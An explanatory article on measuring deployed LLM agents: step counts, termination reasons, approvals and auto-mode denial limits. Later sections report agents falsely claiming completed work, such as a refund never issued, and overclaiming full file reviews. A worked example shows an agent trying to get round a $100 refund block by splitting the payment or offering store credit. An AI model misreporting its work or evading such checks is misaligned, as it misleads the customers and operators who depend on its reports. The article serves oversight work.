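# Monitoring metrics for deployed LLM agents: steps, approvals, corrections, injection signals and tenant-isolation canaries

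## What records does a deployed agent leave, and what can be counted in them?

An LLM agent is a program that lets a large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, act through other software. It can search files, query a database, send a message or issue a payment. Companies use agents for customer support, programming and office work, often with little human attention to each task. Monitoring a deployed agent means recording what it did and using the records to determine how many actions a task took, how often people approved or reversed those actions, and whether the agent accessed data it should not have. These measurements depend on what the software records.

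### The agent loop, and one run of it

Most agents work in a loop. *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide to its toolkit for building agents, describes the steps. The software sends the model a prompt, standing instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far. The model responds with text, tool requests or both. The software runs any requested tools and sends back the results, and the model responds again. The cycle repeats until a response contains no tool request, and that response is the answer. The loop can also end early because something breaks, a person steps in, or it hits a limit on length or spending. Anthropic's toolkit sets neither limit by default.

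Suppose a company operates a support agent for 50 online shops. Each shop is a tenant, one of several customer organisations that share the service. A run is everything the agent does on one task, from the request until it stops. The agent handles 500 runs a day, about ten per tenant. In one run, a shopper writes that a parcel arrived broken and asks for a refund.

| Time | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
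| 10:42:07 | Run starts | Run 312, shop 17, session 88, model version, the shopper's message |
| 10:42:07–10:42:10 | Step 1: model call | The model requests two tool calls |
| 10:42:10–10:42:11 | Two tool calls | `find_order` returns the order and its price, $84; `read_policy` returns the shop's refund rules |
| 10:42:11–10:42:14 | Step 2: model call | The model requests `issue_refund` for $84 |
| 10:42:14–10:43:02 | Approval request | A reviewer allows the refund after 48 seconds |
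| 10:43:02–10:43:03 | Tool call | `issue_refund` succeeds |
| 10:43:03–10:43:06 | Step 3: model call | The model writes to the shopper and requests no tool |
| 10:43:06 | Run ends | Termination reason: completion |

This kind of record, which time-stamps every model call and tool call and links them together, is called a trace. The run has three steps. A step is one cycle in which the software calls the model and the model either calls tools or gives its answer. The run also has three tool calls, which are the model's requests to act outside itself, and one approval request, where the agent pauses to ask a person to allow or refuse an action. The termination reason records why the run ended. If the shopper writes back ten minutes later to ask when the money will arrive, that message starts a new run in the same session, because both runs share one conversation history.

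### Why step counts from two systems may not match

Product documentation usually uses the word "turn", which has no fixed meaning. In Anthropic's toolkit, a turn is one round trip between model and tools, which is roughly a step. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent fixes failing tests in a program. The model runs the tests, then reads two files, then edits one file and reruns the tests, and finally reports that all of them pass. Anthropic counts this as four turns, but only three count toward the cap on turns, because the final text-only response is excluded. A cap of two would have stopped the agent before it edited anything. The same guide also uses "turn" for all the work on a queued message, after which the count toward the cap restarts.

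Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the same loop, but Anthropic's *Monitoring*, which documents its telemetry (the records that software sends to a monitoring system), defines a turn as everything that happens in response to one user prompt. By that definition, the test-fixing task is a single turn. Depending on the unit, that task counts as one, three, four or, if the operator counts tool calls, five, and the refund run counts as one, two or three. An operator who switches products could see the average count fall by two thirds with no change in what the agent does.

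Counting model calls within a run is the most portable way to count steps, but some calls fall outside the agent's main loop. Claude Code, for example, makes extra calls for housekeeping, such as compacting a long conversation, and it can start subagents, secondary agents that make their own model calls. Its telemetry labels each request with the part of the software that issued it, so an operator can separate the main loop from the rest. A model may also request several tools in one response, as in step 1 of the refund run, and so take fewer steps to do the same work.

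Traces are also an unreliable unit of measurement. Claude Code starts one for each user prompt, whereas Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produces one per session, according to *Codex CLI Observability* (Vaughan, 2026). "Actions per trace" therefore covers a single task in Claude Code but a whole conversation in Codex.

### Metrics, events and traces

Monitoring systems store three kinds of record, each suited to different questions. A metric is a total or a distribution over time. Claude Code exports eight, including sessions started, cost, tokens (the fragments of text in which providers measure model use) and decisions on code edits. Metrics take little storage because they don't keep individual cases, so they can show that spending doubled on Tuesday but not which runs were responsible. Anthropic leaves prompt identifiers off its metrics because each new value of a label creates another series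 to store. For the support agent, a run label would add at least 500 series a day to each metric.

An event is a record of one occurrence, such as the reviewer's decision on the refund. That event would include the time, the tool, the verdict and who or what gave it. The operator can use events to calculate the share of refund requests that reviewers allowed for each shop, or to list every refusal. Claude Code attaches each prompt's identifier to the events that follow it, so the operator can reassemble a run. It logs a tool result only if the tool ran, so counting tool calls from results alone misses every action that a person or a rule blocked. Those actions appear only in the decision events.

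A trace consists of spans, which are timed records that each point to the span containing them. In Claude Code, the span for a user prompt contains one span for each model request and one for each tool call, and the tool span separates the time spent waiting for permission from the time spent executing. In the refund run, the refund tool appears to take 49 seconds, but 48 of those were spent waiting for the reviewer. Traces also preserve order, so an operator can check, for example, whether the agent read the refund policy before it proposed the refund. They take up more storage, and in Claude Code they are still a beta feature that operators must switch on. Claude Code redacts the text of prompts and tool inputs by default. Turning redaction off makes traces much more useful for diagnosis, but it also creates another place from which customer data can leak.

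### A shared vocabulary, still unfinished

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, is trying to standardize the names of these records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span called `invoke_agent` for a call to an agent, with fields for the agent's name and version, the model and the conversation. A separate operation, `execute_tool`, covers running a tool. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, an article by the database vendor Greptime, gives the example of a support agent whose span contains a first model call, a query of the order database and a second model call that produces the answer.

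Each model call in that example has a finish reason, which records why the model stopped generating text. The first call finishes with "tool_calls" and the second with "stop". The conventions ask for an error type when an operation fails, but a finish reason describes only one model response and cannot explain why the whole run ended. If a step limit had cut off the refund run after its second step, the last recorded finish reason would have been "tool_calls", as in a healthy run at the same point.

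The conventions are also unstable. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* labels the whole set "Development", and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* now sends readers to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that on August 21 the new repository still had that label and no official release. Greptime notes that version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A query written for the old name finds nothing in records that use the new one. Software that already follows the older format should keep doing so until its operator opts in to the new one, so two components of the same service can emit different versions.

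The more important gap for oversight is that the agent span's required and recommended fields don't include the tenant or a person's approval. Similar gaps exist outside OpenTelemetry. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods commonly keep inputs, outputs and timing, while fewer keep the permissions under which an agent acted. It also cautions that records with the same structure may not mean the same thing, and "turn" is an example of this problem.

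### Seven fields to record

To measure step counts, approvals, corrections and leaks between customers, an operator needs at least seven fields: run, tenant, model version, tool, decision, who or what decided, and termination reason. Claude Code and Codex cover these fields unevenly, judging by Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*.

| Field | Refund run | Claude Code | Codex |
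|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 312 | Prompt identifier on events | Conversation identifier, shared by a whole session |
| Tenant | Shop 17 | Organisation of the signed-in account; custom labels | None among the listed event metadata |
| Model version | Version in use that day | Model name on each request | Model name on events |
| Tool | `issue_refund` | Tool name, partly hidden by default | Tool name on the tool-call counter |
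| Decision | Allowed | Accept or reject | Approved or denied |
| Who or what decided | Reviewer | One of six sources | Configuration or user |
| Termination reason | Completion | In the toolkit's result message | No run-end event among the listed types |

Claude Code records the organisation whose account it uses. A support agent that runs under its operator's account would show the same organisation for all 50 shops, so the operator has to add a separate label identifying the shop. The agent may also reach its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. In that case, Claude Code's decision events list every tool as "mcp_tool" until the operator enables detailed logging, so an order lookup looks the same as a refund.

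An operator may request a model by a general name such as "gpt-4o" and receive a response from a particular dated version. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the requested name and the version that responded. The version that responded is the one to keep, because a change of model is among the first explanations to check when a metric changes.

The field that records who or what made a decision is the easiest to misread. Claude Code distinguishes automatic decisions by configuration, decisions by custom scripts, and four kinds of human response. When someone at the keyboard chooses "don't ask again", the software records that choice as the user's and attributes later calls under the same rule to configuration. In sessions built with the toolkit, those later calls keep the user's label, so an approval rate drawn from toolkit records could count hundreds of automatic permissions as human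 decisions. Versions of Claude Code before 2.1.216 also recorded a failed permission prompt as a person's refusal. The record should therefore include the version of the agent software as well as that of the model, but Anthropic leaves the software version off metrics by default.

Operators have to save the termination reason deliberately. In Claude Code's telemetry, the span that covers a whole prompt always ends with its status unset, whatever happened inside it. The toolkit reports the outcome in a final message to the program that started the agent, and the operator's own code has to copy it into the record. Even then, "completion" means only that the agent stopped on its own. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finishes building software that turns out to be full of bugs. Run 312 would also be recorded as "completion" if the $84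 had gone to the wrong shopper.

### Why the operator has to keep these records

The company supplying the model often can't do this work because it sees only fragments of a run, even though every model call passes through its servers. At three steps a run, the support agent would send its provider 1,500 requests a day, all from one account, and two requests from the same run may not share any label. In a study of how people use agents, Anthropic reports that it has to analyse actions that arrive through its programming interface (API) one at a time and cannot reconstruct the longer sequences they belong to. With Claude Code, its own product, it can link requests and follow a workflow from start to finish.

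Labels can narrow the gap. When Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic with tracing on, it attaches a trace identifier to each model request, which links the operator's records to those on the server. But much of what matters in the refund run never reaches the provider as a separate record, because the refund tool and the approval screen both run on the operator's systems. The provider may later see text reporting that the refund went through, but not who approved it or how long they took to decide.

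The operator therefore has to assign the run and tenant identifiers when the request arrives and pass them to every later step. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, can group spans into one conversation only if every span has a conversation identifier. If the refund tool omits that identifier, the payment won't appear in the conversation that led to it.

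## How many steps does a run take, and what does a change in that number mean?

Most runs are short and a few are very long, so an average step count hides the long ones. The support agent does 1,000 runs in two days. If 990 of them take 8 steps and ten take 200, the median, or middle value, is 8 and the mean is 9.9, and neither would cause concern. Yet the ten long runs use 2,000 of the 9,920 steps, so 1% of the runs account for 20% of the steps. Their share of the bill is probably higher, because each model call resends the conversation so far, which makes late calls in a long run expensive. If those ten runs doubled to 400 steps each, they would use a third of all steps, but the median would stay at 8 and the mean would rise only to 11.9.

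The operator therefore needs to see how steps are distributed across runs, using the median, several high percentiles and the share of all steps taken by the longest 1% of runs. The high percentiles have to go beyond the 99th, the value that 99% of runs don't exceed, because in this example it is only 8 steps. The 200-step runs show up only at the 99.9th percentile.

Real records have a similar shape. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) examined 3.97 million sessions in which agents queried a search service. Nearly half contained a single query, and 90% of the rest contained ten or fewer, but some were much longer. Whether a run is long depends on the work. In *WeaveBench* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, the best attempt at each task took a median of 76 tool calls and a mean of 88, ranging from 14 to 471.

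### How a step limit hides the long runs

A step limit hides how many steps the longest runs would have taken. With a cap of 50, the ten long runs in the example all stop at step 50. The mean drops from 9.9 to 8.4, and the long runs' share of all steps drops from 20% to 6%, although the agent is no more efficient. If the same ten requests later needed 400 steps each, these capped figures would not change.

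Statisticians call such observations censored. The run would have taken at least as many steps as the cap, but the exact number is unknown, so the operator should store "50 or more" instead of 50. The median remains accurate as long as fewer than half of the runs reach the cap, while the mean becomes a lower bound on the true mean.

A cluster of runs at or near the maximum is the usual sign of censoring. *PrimeSeeker* (2026), a study of how to train search agents, compared several collections of recorded runs. One collection had a small cluster near the highest tool-call counts, which may reflect a limit on calls. In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (2026), agents generally used their whole step budget on a task, though one small model used about half. The average step count in that experiment therefore mostly reflects the budget the researchers chose.

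Step counts are harder to compare when caps differ. Suppose half of the shops have a cap of 20 steps and half a cap of 50, with 500 runs in each group. In each group, 20 runs are unfinished after 20 steps. The software stops all 20 in the first group. In the second, 12 finish by step 50 and 8 hit the cap. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, can estimate the share of runs that need more than 50 steps. Of all 1,000 runs, 40 (4%) need more than 20 steps. Of the 20 that could continue, 8 (40%) need more than 50. Multiplying the two percentages gives 1.6%. Dividing 8 by 1,000 gives only 0.8%, because it treats the 20 runs stopped at the lower cap as if none would have needed more than 50 steps.

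The method assumes that runs that were cut off would have continued much like the others. That is reasonable here if the two groups of shops send similar requests. The assumption fails when people interrupt runs because the runs look stuck, since those would probably have been longer than the rest.

### How long agents work in practice

The most detailed public figures on long runs measure time instead of steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on Anthropic's API. For Claude Code, it measured the length of each turn, defined as the time from a human input until the agent finished, stopped to ask a question or was interrupted by the user.

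The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, which monitoring only the median would have missed.

It then declined somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that a doubling of users between January and mid-February changed the mix of sessions, and that people came back from the holidays to more tightly defined work. The newsletter Latent Space says the same chart shows a rebound after Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model. The earlier rise had been smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models weren't the only cause. It suggests that experienced users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed, but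 couldn't measure any of these separately.

The study covers one company's models, and its durations come from one product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. Duration is also only loosely related to the amount of work, because a faster model or subagents working in parallel shorten a turn. The study's other main source is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API. Because Anthropic sampled calls rather than tasks, agents that make many calls per task are overrepresented. In the 1,000-run example, one in five steps in a random sample would come from the ten long runs.

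Later figures are higher, but they don't measure quite the same thing. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* used Claude Code telemetry from companies that use Jellyfish's engineering analytics. In spring 2026 it found that turns lasted a median of 1 minute, with a 99th percentile of 27 minutes and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. Its method counts every turn as at least one minute, so the median can't be lower. It also includes idle time. In a small sample of the longest runs, one agent had been going for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process, and another was checking something every ten minutes without producing any output. The gap between 45 and 94 minutes is therefore weak evidence that agents did twice as much work.

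In Jellyfish's data, the 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes during the model's early adoption, then settled near 90 by late April, within the 70 to 100 minutes typical of Opus 4.6. An operator who compared the two weeks before the model change with the two weeks after could have mistaken the effect of people trying out the new model for a lasting change.

Outside programming, the evidence comes mainly from what developers report. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and kept the answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, about 68% said ten or fewer and 47% said fewer than five. These figures are developers' estimates, some of the respondents came from the researchers' own professional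 networks, and the survey closed in October 2025. The number of steps before a person intervenes can also be smaller than the number in the whole run. The refund run, for example, takes three steps, but only two of them come before the reviewer intervenes.

Interviews in the same study covered 20 deployments and help explain the low numbers. In 16 of them, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance, and teams described setting step limits deliberately. A short run in such a system mostly reflects a design decision and is weak evidence of how far the agent could get unaided.

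### Why the number might rise

If the support agent's mean rises from 8 steps per run to 10 in a month, there are several possible causes, but each should leave other evidence in the records.

| Possible cause | What else should change |
|---|---|
| Harder requests | More runs of the kinds that were always long; little change within each kind |
| New model or agent software | A shift on the day the version changed, across many shops |
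| Failing tool | More errors and retries on that tool |
| Repeated actions | More identical calls, and more steps that bring in nothing new |
| More freedom | A change in permissions, followed by longer runs where it applies |

Harder requests are the first cause to check because they can raise the step count without any change in the agent. Suppose that in March 80% of requests ask where an order is and take 6 steps on average, while 20% are refund disputes and take 16, so the overall mean is 8. In April disputes rise to 40% of requests and the mean rises to 10, although neither kind of request takes more steps. Weighting April's average for each kind by its share of March's requests gives 8 again. The operator should sort requests by what the shopper first asked, because sorting by later events, such as whether the agent issued a refund, makes the categories depend on the agent's behaviour.

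Ignoring task difficulty has misled researchers too, because it can make a long run look like a failing one. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs of three coding agents on a standard set of software bugs, and found that failed runs were consistently longer and varied more in length. They were 12 to 82% longer, according to the summary in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code.

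Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, could test that conclusion because nearly all of their 19 agents had attempted the same 500 tasks, giving 9,374 runs. When they compared each agent's runs across tasks, the failed runs were longer than the successful ones, but when they compared different agents on the same task, the failed runs were shorter. Hard tasks take more steps and also fail more often, which is enough to link length with failure. The same-task comparison has a weakness too, since the agents that succeed on a given task may run on better models. Still, an operator can learn very little from a raw correlation between length and failure about whether length is the problem.

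The same study includes two runs of nearly equal length on one bug, by agents that used the same software with different models. The first took 37 actions, made a single edit and fixed the bug. The second took 36 actions, edited the code repeatedly, introduced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

Changes to the model or software are easier to isolate if the records include the version of each. The operator can send a fixed set of old requests through the old and new versions in a test environment, or randomly assign live requests to the two for a while. Software changes matter as much as model changes. Willison (2026) relays Anthropic's explanation of a fault introduced into Claude Code on March 26, when the model hadn't changed. The program was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once when a user resumed a session after an hour of inactivity. Instead, it did so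 on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

A new model can also divide the same work into a different number of tool calls. *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can install and run research software, found that Grok-4.20 issued only 10.4 commands per task on average, but these chained together many operations and broke down into 115.3 parts. If an operator switched to a model that does this, the number of tool calls could fall steeply even though the agent did just as much.

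The number of steps per run also depends on who the customers are. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. Prompts from people who appeared to be novices at the task typically led to about five actions, compared with 12 for experts. The difference shrank but remained after the researchers accounted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the user's occupation and the model family. A shop whose customers write precise, detailed requests might raise the support agent's average for the same reason.

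Finally, the number of steps may rise because people let the agent do more. *Agentic coding* reports about 16 actions per turn in sessions where Claude made most of the planning decisions, and about eight where the user made most of the execution decisions. In August 2026, Anthropic moved many Claude Code users from manual approvals to automatic checks, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists longer uninterrupted work as one of the benefits. The support agent's step-count chart should also show the date of any change to its permissions.

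### Counting loops and stalls

Three counts help to identify runs that have stopped making progress. The first is repeated identical calls, where the agent uses the same tool with the same inputs. The second is tool failures, measured both as a share of each tool's calls and as consecutive failures. The third is steps that return no new information, such as a search that finds only orders the run has already seen. Each count takes some judgement to interpret. An agent that checks twice whether a payment has cleared may be doing its job, so the operator should compare the results as well as the requests. An agent can also loop without making identical calls, by rewording the same search.

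*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested signals of this kind on 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. One agent coordinated the work, a second searched for information and a third ran computations. The coordinator had a limit of eight steps and eight tool calls. The software issued warnings during a run when it detected repeated actions, alternation between two actions, streaks of tool failures or a series of steps that added little.

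Of the 165 runs, 98 ended with an answer the coordinator marked usable and 67 didn't. Across the three difficulty levels, a total of 83 runs had at least one warning, and 56 of those were among the 67 failures. The other 27 recovered and produced a usable answer. In one of them, a question about the butterfat content of ice cream, three computation attempts failed in a row, but the agent had gathered sound evidence and still answered. A rule that stopped every run at its first warning would have cut short most of the failures, but also 27 of the 98 runs that produced a usable answer. It's unclear how many correct answers that would have lost, because "usable" didn't mean correct. A model that graded 30 of the usable answers against the reference answers judged only 12 to be right.

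Failed runs that drew warnings used on average 58% of their tokens after the first warning, which is roughly what stopping them there could have saved. The researchers preferred to redirect the agent. In a trial on ten tasks of middle difficulty, they had it vary its searches after a loop warning and open its sources after a warning about missing evidence. Eight runs produced usable answers. The share of tokens used after a warning fell to 30%, from 64% for that difficulty level in the main experiment, but only one run in the trial both drew a warning and failed, so the comparison is almost no evidence of an improvement.

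The number of tool calls had a weaker correlation with failure (0.18) than the tool error rate (0.39) or the presence of any warning (0.55), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The eight-call cap probably weakened the first correlation, because it kept the longest runs from standing out. The study also used only one agent design and one benchmark. Even so, it gives operators some reason to look at what happened in the steps before worrying about how many there were.

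Li and colleagues also define a ratio for the cost of the long tail, which is the cost of runs that end without a usable result divided by the cost of all runs. If all ten 200-step runs in the opening example failed and every other run succeeded, the failure rate would be 1%, but the failed runs would account for 20% of all steps.

### Are fewer steps better?

A lower step count saves money but isn't necessarily an improvement, because the agent may be stopping too soon. *Inside the Scaffold* points out that when agents with shorter runs succeed more often, the cause could be efficient searching, software that forces early endings or a low step limit.

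*SceneActBench* (2026), which has agents reconstruct three-dimensional scenes by writing code, describes three runs of very different lengths. In the first, the agent edited its code six times and stopped at step 8 without rendering the scene, and every direction it had set was wrong. In the second, the agent checked the rendered scene four times, stopped at step 19 and found every movable object. The third run reached the 80-step limit after 12 tool errors and 13 checks, and the agent found no movable objects. These runs show that the shortest run can be a bad one and that checking doesn't help an agent that can't act on what it sees, but the researchers picked them as illustrations, so they don't show how common each pattern is.

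Larger comparisons also found that agents that check do better. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents succeeded more often when they gathered context before editing and put effort into testing the result, both of which take steps. In *DeployBench*, failed runs spent less time inspecting the environment than successful ones and more time repeating installation attempts. A run can still succeed through a poor process. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites earlier work in which many coding runs passed their tests through brittle trial and error.

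An operator can tell an efficient short run from a careless one by counting duplicated work and necessary checks separately. *PrimeSeeker* counted duplicated work in its own collection of relatively short runs and found fewer duplicate searches and page visits than in the other collections. This suggests that at least some of the reduction in steps came from cutting redundant work.

The support agent's most important check, reading the refund policy, doesn't affect its step count. In run 312 the model requested `find_order` and `read_policy` together in step 1, so without the policy check the run would still take three steps, and only the number of tool calls would fall, from three to two. The operator can instead calculate the share of `issue_refund` calls that come after a `read_policy` call in the same run. A drop in that share from 99% to 80% would mean that one refund in five is now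 issued without the agent reading the policy first.

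## Why did the run stop?

An agent that ends a run after eight steps may have finished its task, given up or stopped to ask a question. The step count is the same in all three cases, so the operator also needs to know why the run ended. Eight categories of termination reason are enough for the support agent.

| Why the run stopped | Result type in Anthropic's toolkit | What a rise may mean |
|---|---|---|
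| The agent declares the task done | `success` | Easier requests, or an agent that stops too soon |
| The agent asks a question | `success`, if the question is in its final message | Vaguer requests, missing access, or a model that asks more |
| The agent refuses, or reports that it can't do the task | `success` | More requests outside the shops' rules, a broken tool, or a more cautious model |
| Step or budget limit | `error_max_turns` or `error_max_budget_usd` | Harder requests, loops, or a lower limit |
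| Error | `error_during_execution` or `error_max_structured_output_retries` | An outage, or a change to a tool or data format |
| Denial limit | None of its own | A rule that blocks necessary work, or an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions |
| A person interrupts | None of its own | A slow or mistaken agent, or people watching more closely |
| Nobody responds to an approval request | None while the run is waiting | Too few reviewers, or requests that nobody sees |

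The first three reasons share the result type `success`, so the operator can't log the result type as the termination reason.

### Result types and stop reasons

Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK normally ends a run with a message that carries one of five result types. `success` means only that the loop ended normally. Two types mean that the run reached its limit on steps or on spending. `error_during_execution` covers anything that breaks the loop, such as an API failure or a cancelled request, so a run that a person cancels may get the same type as one stopped by an outage. The fifth type means that the agent had to return data in a fixed format and didn't produce a valid version within the allowed retries.

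The same message also includes a stop reason, Anthropic's term for the finish reason of the model's last response. Anthropic lists `end_turn` for when the response finished normally, `max_tokens` for when it hit the output length limit, `refusal` for when the model declined the request, and `tool_use` for when the response ended in a tool call. A run that hits its step limit might show either `end_turn` or `tool_use`, depending on what the model was doing at the time.

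The operator has to read the two fields together. `success` with `end_turn` is the ordinary case. `success` with `max_tokens` suggests that the shopper received a message cut off partway. `success` with `refusal` means that the loop ended normally because the model declined. But some refusals have a different stop reason. If the agent explains that a refund falls outside the shop's policy, it has finished its response normally, so the stop reason is likely to be `end_turn`. The operator has to read the final message to find those runs.

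Claude can also ask a question either in its final message, which ends the run as a `success`, or through a dedicated tool, which keeps the run open until someone answers. If a new version of the agent switches from one method to the other, the number of runs that end in a question will change even if the agent asks just as often.

Some runs leave an incomplete result or none. After a session crash, the cost fields may read zero even if the run was expensive. If the process or the connection fails, the toolkit delivers no result message. A run without a result may therefore have failed or still be waiting for a reviewer, and the operator needs a rule to tell which, such as marking a run abandoned when an approval request has gone unanswered for 24 hours. The operator's own code can also lose error results, because a one-off query raises an exception right after delivering one. A program that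 saves results only after the loop finishes will miss them unless it handles the exception.

### Letting the agent record its own status

In AppWorld, a test in which agents handle tasks such as email, payments and shopping in simulated apps, the agent itself writes `success` or `fail` to a database when it finishes. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined published AppWorld runs from four agent designs. Two designs wrote `success` every time they finished, so their status did not show whether they had done the task. The other two sometimes wrote `fail`. After excluding 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped partway and wrote no status, Advani was left with 1,879 failed runs from these two designs. The agent had written `success` in 1,425 of them (76%). The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, so the percentage is a poor guide to current agents.

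In Anthropic's toolkit, the software assigns the result type, so an agent can't record `success` for a run that hit its step limit. In AppWorld, the agent can record that it stopped normally without completing the task, which the toolkit's result types can't express. An operator can get both advantages by having the software record how the loop ended and the agent report a separate status.

### Why agents ask and people interrupt

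Anthropic's February 2026 study breaks down why Claude Code stops to consult its user and why users interrupt it, based on samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

| Why Claude stops itself | Share | Why people interrupt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical context it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was too slow, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
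| To have a vague or partial request explained | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access it didn't have | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude labelled the reason for each pause or interruption from its context, and Anthropic then grouped similar reasons, merging some groups by hand. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying sessions to check the labels. The listed reasons cover 92% of Claude's stops and only 68% of the interruptions. Finishing the task isn't among Claude's reasons, so its percentages appear to describe only the stops in which it needed something from the user. They show how common each reason was among those stops and don't measure how often an agent asks.

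Even with those limits, the breakdown shows why an operator should record the reason for each question or interruption. Changing the agent's setup may prevent the 12% of stops caused by missing credentials or access. The 13% caused by vague requests depend more on the people making them. At least 19% of interruptions came from people who had enough help, wanted to take over or had changed their minds, none of which implies that Claude had made a mistake. The largest group of interruptions, context and corrections, is harder to interpret because it combines the agent's errors with information the user had left out.

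Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and its questions increased faster with complexity than people's interruptions. Anthropic sees this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that the numbers may be affected by product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude prepares a plan before it changes anything. If the support agent starts asking more questions, the operator should first check whether refund disputes have become more common, as with a rise in the step count.

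### The denial limit

A denial is an automatic refusal of an action the agent proposes. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user and decides whether to allow or block them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent receives each denial with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. Anthropic says that after three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the model, returns control to a person and falls back to manual approvals. In an unattended run, nobody is there to approve actions, so Claude Code ends the process.

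Suppose the support agent has a similar denial limit, and a rule blocks refunds above $100. A shopper asks for $150. The agent proposes the full amount, then two payments of $75 in a single request, then a $150 store credit. The classifier blocks all three, and the run ends at the denial limit. The agent might have been trying to evade the rule, but the same record would appear if the shop had recently raised its refund limit to $200 and nobody had updated the rule. The operator has to read the blocked actions to find out which happened.

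False alarms alone should rarely produce three denials in a row. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% on its employees' tool calls. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three given calls in a row all being blocked by mistake would be about 1 in 16 million. They aren't independent, because an agent whose harmless action is blocked will probably try something similar next, but three denials in a row are still worth investigating. The chance of reaching the limit of 20 by mistake grows with the length of the session. At the same rate, a session with 5,000 harmless actions would be expected to produce 20 false alarms.

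The limit doesn't apply to every agent built on Claude Code. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists Manual mode as the starting mode for unattended command-line runs and for agents built with the toolkit, so an operator who wants the classifier and its limit must turn on auto mode. In Manual mode, if the operator's program has no way to ask a person, the toolkit denies any tool call that needs permission. The agent then usually tries something else or reports that it couldn't proceed.

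A run can be logged as a success even when the agent didn't complete the task. *Permission Modes*, a page from an unofficial course on Claude Code, shows the result of a run in which the user asked the agent to write a file outside the project folder. The software denied the write, and the agent explained that it needed permission. The agent never wrote the file, but the result type was `success` and the error flag was false. The only structured sign of trouble was a separate list of permission denials, which an operator should save alongside the result type.

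### Agents that report work they haven't done

In that example the agent at least admitted that it had failed. *MCAIR* (2026), a study of false completion reports, separates whether the record of the run supports that the agent completed the task from whether the agent claims in its final report that it did. An agent that admits its failure has reported faithfully. The dangerous case is an agent that claims to have done more than it did, because neither the shopper nor the log gives the operator a reason to investigate.

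Advani also analysed 9,876 customer-service runs from tau2-bench, in which agents built on eight recent model families helped simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Software checked whether each company's database ended in the state the task required. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (36%) ended with a message claiming success. In one, an airline agent told the customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card, but the database had no record of it. The share of failures with such a claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

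The share of claimed successes that are false is more useful to an operator, who sees the claims before knowing which runs failed. In the retail tasks, 3,134 runs succeeded and about 420 failed but ended with a claim of success. If every successful run also ended with such a claim, about 12% of the claims were false.

The telecoms tasks were an exception, with false claims in only 3% of failures. In these tasks, the simulated customer could check the service's state independently, which may have exposed false claims before the run ended. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on one set of tasks and 15 false claims.

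Agents also overstate how thoroughly they have worked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 recent models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service, and then checked which files the agents had opened. Seeing a single line unique to a file counted as opening it, and every collection was small enough for the models to process. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). They explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of those 774 runs (53%), didn't disclose the gap in another 213 (28%), and admitted it in 152 (20%).

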